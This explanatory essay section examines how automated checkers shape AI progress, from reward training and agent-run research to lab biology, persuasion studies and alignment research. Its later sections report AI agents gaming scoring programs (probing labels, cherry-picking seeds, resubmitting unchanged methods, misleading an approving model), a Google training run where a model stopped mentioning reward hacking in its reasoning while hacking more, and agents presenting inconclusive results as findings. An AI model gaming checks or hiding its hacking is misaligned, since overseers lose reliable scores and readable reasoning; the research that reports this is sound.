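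There is less evidence for the stronger conclusion, that the trained model's reasoning was all in the base model already. Yue and colleagues measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and they looked like answers the base model was likely to produce itself. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. The models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether much more training would change the result. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the base model's coverage was still higher in the end.

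A 2026 reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accepts that standard RLVR often fails to extend what a model can solve, and attributes this to a lack of successful attempts to learn from. A model could learn most from problems just beyond its reach, but they give it no signal. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get around this. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and practice on easier problems raises that to one in 100, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain a success that the model can learn from. By the paper's standard, training has extended what the model can solve only if problems that the base model failed become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

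Goedel-Prover-V2, the small theorem prover from the previous section, was trained in a similar way, on generated theorems of increasing difficulty, with Lean checking the proofs. Its proofs became less varied late in training, which fits the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, so several versions of the model were averaged to counter this. The model's success against a much larger rival shows how much training can achieve. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the rival was a different model and not Goedel-Prover's own base model given more attempts.

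Yue and colleagues also suggest having the model interact with its environment over several turns during training. Models have used compiler messages to find Lean proofs that they were unlikely to produce in direct attempts, so training on such exchanges might add abilities that training on single answers does not. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that ordinary RLVR mostly helped models of modest size find, in a few attempts, solutions that had previously taken them many.

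Small models can also acquire abilities from larger ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. DeepSeek had trained R1 with RLVR, so the small model benefited indirectly from an oracle that its own training never used. Some of the benefit must also have come from R1's larger base model.

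### Skills on tasks without an oracle

If training needs an oracle, models should improve fastest where oracles exist. Wei predicted this "jagged edge". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most evidence on whether AI can automate AI research comes from tasks whose results are easy to check.

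Their evidence for the other side of the chasm is a study all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

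The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one task in OpenAI's own scaffold, made nearly all the same mistakes.

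This fits the idea that skills learned from oracles carry over poorly, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether an experiment answers an interesting question. But some of the failures need another explanation. Both papers exceeded the length limit, which a program can check instantly. The agents also had a rough check on quality from AI reviewers, who read their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They couldn't act on useful feedback, perhaps as much because of the length of the task as the lack of an oracle.

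Two papers are also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. One round of results can show a gap but not whether it is widening. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known evidence that skills do carry over to tasks a model was not trained on. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and it learned to find and exploit flaws through training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. If so, a developer can create a dangerous capability without building an oracle for it, and a list of the oracles used in training would not cover everything the model can do.

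The case is weaker evidence about work without oracles. Programming and exploit-writing both have reliable checks that are easy to run, and Mythos Preview could use those checks while it worked. Ordinary programming also includes repairing security bugs, so the two skills overlap. Logic flaws are a better test, but the evidence is mixed, since the model found many for Anthropic but did poorly in Semgrep's benchmark.

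Models' code has improved in ways no test suite checks, as METR found when maintainers reviewed changes by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the improvement may have come from human feedback or other training rather than an oracle.

### A penalty on the model's reasoning

A wrong candidate that passes the oracle during a search affects one result. In training, it earns the same reward as a correct one, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar wrong candidates. Developers try to prevent this by penalising reward hacking, but the penalty depends on another imperfect check, which the model can also learn to satisfy.

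Google described such a case in October 2026. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by hacking less or by writing about it less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end.

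If those signs are a fair measure of hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the misapplied penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the penalised run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which ordinary training against an imperfect oracle could also produce. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

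## Biology, chemistry and persuasion

A program can confirm a crash or a proof within seconds, but someone has to make and test a new drug to find out whether it works. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". A failed experiment is only partially informative because it may not show whether the idea was wrong or the experimenter made a mistake.

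In the cost formula (*a* + *c*) / *p*, the cost of a check, *c*, is large here, so it is worth raising the chance of success, *p*, before testing anything. The formula also leaves out manual skill. A language model can write a laboratory procedure, but a person or a robot has to carry it out.

### The novice trial

The largest test of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

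Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

Laboratory instruments measured the results, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to. For the DNA task, participants could send off samples every day and get a report within 24 hours. Even someone who did nothing else would have had fewer than 40 rounds of feedback in eight weeks, while a coding agent with a fast test suite can have that many in an hour.

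Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. When they pooled all five of the trial's tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. A modest benefit is therefore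 more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for those models and those users.

Many of the users may not have got as much help from the models as they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

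The trial was itself a slow and expensive check on how dangerous a model is. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

AI helps novices much more when an answer key can mark their work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, an increase from about 5 percent to 17 percent according to *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher than these novices when they worked alone,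 so the novices' involvement sometimes lowered the score.

The gap between these results and the laboratory trial may reflect participants' choice of materials and methods as well as their manual skill. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded.

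The success rate at the laboratory bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count. It could be lower for novices in general, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The models had often given wrong advice about the plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Planning thus depended on the model, and a new trial with current models might find a larger benefit, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what they can do for a novice.

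### Computer predictions as partial oracles

In biology and chemistry, programs can predict the results of some experiments, such as what shape a protein will have and how well it will bind to another molecule. An agent can use these predictions as scores to search through many designs, much as AlphaEvolve searches through algorithms, but a design that scores well may still fail in the laboratory.

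Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a search of this kind. Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and are an early step towards many drugs. It ran existing open-source design programs, scored their output with prediction programs, and picked the designs to test. It succeeded against 14 of 15 targets.

Adaptyv Bio tested 1,320 designs that the predictions had let through and found that 354, or 26.8 percent, attached to their targets. The rate varied widely between targets, and one target had no successes, although there were more than 80 designs per target on average. The physical test also had errors. Adaptyv measured every design in duplicate and at five concentrations, but still had to exclude one target because the measurements were poor.

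Testing a designed protein costs far more than running a crash detector. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, estimates that the laboratory work probably cost more than $100,000. If that covers all 1,320 designs, each test cost at least $76 and each working protein at least $280. A better prediction program would reduce the cost per working protein even if the price of a test stayed the same, because fewer tested designs would fail.

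A better prediction program may also explain why Claude did so well. On one target, 80 percent of its designs worked, compared with 38.3 percent of similar designs in an earlier competition between human designers. This puzzled the computational biologist Claus Wilke, because Claude had used the same kinds of program as everyone else. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) considered several explanations, including luck and recent progress in the field. In a follow-up post two days later, Wilke settled on one, drawing on an analysis by the protein designer Brandon Frenz. Claude had been instructed to score designs with a new prediction program, which was faster and apparently more accurate than its rivals. Frenz also thinks an expert could get similar results for under $200 by running the programs directly.

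The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's designs worked when it handled all the targets in one session, and 22.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's did. The gap is small compared with the differences between models in writing exploits. But both models are strong, so the result doesn't show that a weak one could have managed the same programs. An expert had also written Claude 16,000 words of instructions, so it didn't work out the method alone. Horsman argues that the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now run such a search by describing what they want. A rerun with the same instructions and an older scoring program would show more directly how much the new program contributed.

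Agents are also making the predictions cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 prediction and design programs run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. Anthropic had allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target in the binder project, so the saving is considerable. But a faster program that makes the same mistakes still passes the same bad designs, which limits how much a longer search can achieve.

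### Automated laboratories

Claude did not use the laboratory results to revise its binders, so the physical oracle selected the successful designs but gave the search no feedback. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how self-driving laboratories provide that feedback. Software chooses the next experiment and turns it into instructions, machines carry them out, and the software analyses the data and updates its predictions before choosing again. These laboratories have worked on new materials, chemical synthesis and proteins. Language models are a recent addition, and often connect the equipment, its software and its users.

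*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes a laboratory that runs such cycles and adjusts its procedures to the state of its instruments. According to the paper, other automated platforms are seriously limited because they can't perceive what is happening in the experiment. If a robot spills a sample without detecting it, the search may discard a good candidate.

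Automation makes each test cheaper, but even an automated laboratory allows far fewer attempts than software does. A laboratory that tested 100 candidates every day would need ten weeks to test 7,000, the number that Beck and colleagues' circle-packing search went through in under five hours. It would need 27 years to test a million, the number of samples FunSearch used to find its cap set.

With so few attempts, the choice of the next experiment matters a great deal. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the evidence that the scientists had at the time and had to commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, while the weakest of the five agents met 18.4 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments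 well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

These scores depend on what the original laboratory decided, which may not have been the best choice. An agent could lose points for a better idea, and nobody can tell without running the experiment. The benchmark also had only 20 tasks, with one run each, so the order of the middle-ranked agents is unreliable.

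The result of an experiment can also be difficult to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, notes that daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In such cases, a person or a model may still have to judge the result even if a machine performs the test.

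*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, concludes that automated laboratories have shown AI can close parts of the research cycle within a fixed set-up. It doesn't regard them as evidence that AI can work unattended as a general scientist. Scientists' experience seems consistent with this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

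### Measuring persuasion

An argument succeeds when it changes someone's mind, and researchers usually have to ask that person whether it did. The check takes minutes, but it needs a new person each time, because someone who has already heard the argument can't react to it as new. People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the argument, and a change of opinion may not last.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model. The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in average opinion between people the AI had tried to persuade and a control group it had not tried to persuade.

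The average effect was 9.4 points. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so measuring lasting change requires waiting. The experiments also measured stated opinions, not votes or other behaviour. Participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI.

The experiments were so large because detecting small differences in persuasiveness takes many people. Assume that individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two arguments, researchers would need about 700 people to hear each one. For a 1-point difference, they would need about 6,300. Researchers comparing thousands of slightly different arguments this way would soon run out of participants.

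Results from one setting may not carry over to another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing AI with human persuaders. It found practically no difference in persuasiveness on average, but about three quarters of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

### A scoring model trained on people's reactions

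Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At about nine minutes each, the average for the experiments, those conversations took roughly 8,400 hours of people's time. Once trained, the model could score new replies without a person's help. At each turn of a new conversation, a persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

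Using the scorer raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Across the small and large Llama models, the scorer added 2.3 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation makes a model 1.6 to 1.8 points more persuasive, so the scorer's gain was equivalent to that from roughly 20 to 30 times as much computation. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

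The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's ability, because the scorer that chose between its outputs was itself a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Anyone without such a scorer would have to train one on the reactions of tens of thousands of people or on someone else's data.

Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar to one another for choosing among them to help much. How a developer trained the model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the scorer added to any group of models.

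The scorer also measured only persuasion, so a false claim that persuaded people scored as well as a true one. With the scorer, the Llama models made more factual claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. However, the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

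### Simulated audiences

Using language models as the audience would be cheaper. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) showed models the same arguments that real people had read, and found that the models' judgements differed from those people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds. A search that relied on models as its audience could therefore settle on arguments that persuade models but not people.

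*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated person intended to be a more realistic audience. The person has a network of beliefs, each with a probability. When a message arrives, the simulator splits it into separate claims, updates the probabilities, and writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The paper also reports conversations with 171 real people, in which AI persuaders changed opinions in both text and speech. That sample is large enough to show that persuasion occurred, but small for testing whether a simulator can distinguish a good argument from a slightly better one.

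Hackenburg and colleagues' scorer is the strongest evidence that a model can stand in for an audience, because the replies it chose were more persuasive to new participants. But it was trained on tens of thousands of real reactions, and both the reactions and the later tests came from British adults in paid online surveys. Only another experiment with people could show whether its scores hold for a different population or kind of opinion.

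## AI research and alignment research

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers, without lab work or feedback from an audience. Much of what they want to improve is already a number. A developer who changes how a language model trains can measure the training loss (how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), time the run, and score the finished model on benchmarks. An agent can use any of these numbers as an oracle.

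Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of its problems have a metric, such as how often a model agrees to a harmful request, but others, such as whether a model is hiding a goal, do not. If agents mainly speed up research that has an automated oracle, AI systems may become more capable faster than researchers learn to make them safe.

### Automated experiments

The simplest automated research loop is a search over versions of training code. An agent edits the code, trains a small model, and keeps the edit if the score improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI systems that improve AI, mentions a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that ran 700 overnight experiments on his own training code. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model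 to a fixed standard in the shortest time.

An automated score doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a coding agent gets a research project's training code and has four hours on a GPU to measurably improve the training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. Although the oracle was the same, whether they could attempt the task at all depended almost entirely on how much reasoning they were allowed.

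### Experiments with and without a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to separate a model's judgement about experiments from its skill at programming. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

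The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needed, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months.

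Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and varies little between runs. To find out how much easy verification helped, they made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the validation data and the scores. The table shows the compute multipliers of two models.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
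| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score cut both multipliers by half or slightly more. Replacing Opus 5.0 with Opus 4.5 cut them by a factor of eight with the score visible and more than nine with it hidden. The model therefore mattered much more than the oracle on these tasks. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, so the evidence is thin. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the models might compare better with experts who couldn't see it either.

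When the score was hidden, the models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. A strong model can therefore partly replace a missing oracle by building one, which is another reason it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the oracle's.

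Even when the models had a score, they sometimes misread it. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. The best human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different starting values, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for an improvement.

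The models also stayed close to known methods. Another model classified 540 of their final submissions and found none with a truly new component. But it found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have rewarded invention.

Better predictions could let researchers skip some experiments and spend the GPU time on ones whose results are harder to predict. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The leading models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

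### What OpenAI's agents complete

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Their estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

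This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if agents succeeded wherever they had an oracle. Code that runs a model has good automated checks, because a program can compare its output with the existing code's and measure its speed. An agent monitoring a training run has plenty of numbers to look at, but they don't show whether it has interpreted them correctly. A false alarm may look just like a real problem until an engineer investigates.

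The difficulty of the tasks is a more likely explanation. An agent that watches a training run mostly has to read and compare figures, so it may seldom need to search for a solution. Code for running large models has to work with a company's existing systems and use its hardware efficiently. Each realistic test may also require a lot of hardware and time.

OpenAI's figures can't show whether agents' capabilities depend on automated oracles or on the model, because the tasks differ in many ways besides their oracles. The figures also cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents, and an agent can finish a task without human help and still get it wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, but that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

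### Weak models as teachers

Alignment researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. To study this problem now, researchers have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers look for a way to train the strong model on those labels that still brings out its full abilities.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

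PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

"Accuracy with correct labels" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the right answers. If that is 80 percent and the weak model's accuracy is 60 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The nine agents ran in parallel and worked 800 hours in total, compared with roughly 112 for two people working eight hours a day. The result is still striking, because researchers had regarded the problem as open.

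The team of nine agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when each agent started from a different research direction than when all nine chose freely, because agents left to choose soon converged on a few ideas. Early trials also suggested that the agents benefited from the training records as well as the score. If an experiment failed because of a bad setting, an agent could find the cause in the records and try again, while a search guided only by scores might have discarded the whole idea.

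### Attempts to game the score

The agents didn't have the correct labels for the test data, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program any number of times. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Others trained many versions of a model with different random starting values, kept the one that happened to score best, and built on it.

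Agents also found shortcuts in two other datasets. In one, where models had to recognise correct answers to mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the other, where models had to judge whether programs were correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. Both tricks raised the score without showing anything about how a weak model can teach a strong one.

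Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair to the test environment. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With unlimited submissions, the agents could also use results on the test data to guide their search, so the best method's score of 0.97 probably overstates how well it would do on fresh data.

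The researchers therefore checked the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best method also worked on the mathematics and programming datasets, after some changes to its settings. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's training system, and the score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

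A larger difficulty is that calculating a PGR requires the correct labels. The researchers have them because both models in the experiment are much weaker than a person. People supervising a system smarter than they are won't have those labels. The agents can still discover methods that would work in that situation, but nobody can use the score to confirm that the methods work there.

### Alignment failures with benchmarks

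*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for small open models. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The design addresses several weaknesses in the earlier experiment. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method had to improve every benchmark, or its total score was zero. It also failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.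 The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to check the results.

The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for a form of reward hacking. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In most cases, the models also behaved better in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts a model through invented scenarios. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over in this way.

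The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best methods did better on all seven behaviours that these ideas covered. But the humans could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore come from the oracle, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and humans. Costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher.

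A review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will score almost two points too high on average. Other agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the model that approved their code, but none of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

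In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of Petri audit that measured its success, and that audit can't show whether the model would behave as well as the released one in other ways.

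### Questions without an oracle

A model with a hidden goal might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. If it then passes as often as a model without a hidden goal, a pass is no evidence that a model lacks one, and repeating the test would not change that.

Nobody can directly test how a model will behave in situations that haven't arisen yet. Researchers can only keep some situations out of training and see whether good behaviour carries over to them. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model directly on cases like those in a behavioural test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

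Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped. A developer who looked only at the first test could have judged direct training a success, because a model could score well either by learning to behave well or by learning only to pass the test. The separate audits revealed the difference, though they also cover only a sample of situations.

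As another substitute, Chen and colleagues recommend testing safety measures on models that imitate misbehaviour. If researchers instruct a model to sabotage its work, they know the sabotage is there and can count how often a monitoring system catches it. This gives them an oracle, but a model with a hidden goal of its own might act differently from one that was told to misbehave.

Many decisions about what to study can be checked only against expert judgement. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026; unrelated to TasteVal), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs and uses only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, but the estimated agreement between humans was still only 77 percent. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent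 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that used such a model to choose its research projects would have a very weak oracle, and the human preferences could also be wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

One hope is that AI systems will do alignment research and people will check it. This relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. A completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve, and someone who couldn't build a phone can still tell whether it works. If alignment research is like this, people could safely use the work of systems much more capable than themselves.

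The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that checking work isn't, in general, easier than producing it. His example from computer science is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A common reply is that a person who asks for work only needs to recognise some good answers, not judge every possible one. If a program is too complicated to understand, they can ask for a simpler one, or for one with a proof that it stops. Wentworth answers that this fails if the producer is trying to get past the checker, because a bad answer may then look simple and obviously correct. People could also overestimate how easy checking is from everyday experience, since they tend to delegate tasks whose results they can judge.

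Others propose using AI to help with the checking. A security flaw in a large program is hard to find but usually much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. For example, the crash detectors described earlier can confirm a memory error within seconds, however long an agent took to find it. One AI system could therefore look for faults in another's work and show them to a person.

Confirming every flaw an AI reports doesn't establish that no flaws remain. One input is enough to prove that a program can crash, but proving that it never crashes requires ruling out a crash on every possible input. Most safety claims are of this broader kind, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal or that a plan contains no dangerous step. A proof checker can sometimes verify a claim about all inputs, but only after someone has stated it formally, and researchers have no agreed formal definition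 of a hidden goal.

Wentworth also argues that people would rarely notice a flaw they couldn't confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Juries often reach the wrong verdict even though lawyers on each side point out the faults in the other's case. Critics of the comparison to juries reply that they may go wrong for other reasons.

The experiments with automated researchers give some support to both sides. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than coming up with them would have taken. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that people can't follow. The same researchers tried hard to protect a score from gaming, but failed to predict any of the ways the agents gamed it. They found those tricks afterwards, when they could inspect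 the agents' work and the agents had little reason to hide it.

### Which research will speed up more?

There is already evidence that AI is speeding up capabilities research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has at least doubled the pace of capabilities progress, compared with the pace before AI contributed much to the research. The company said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

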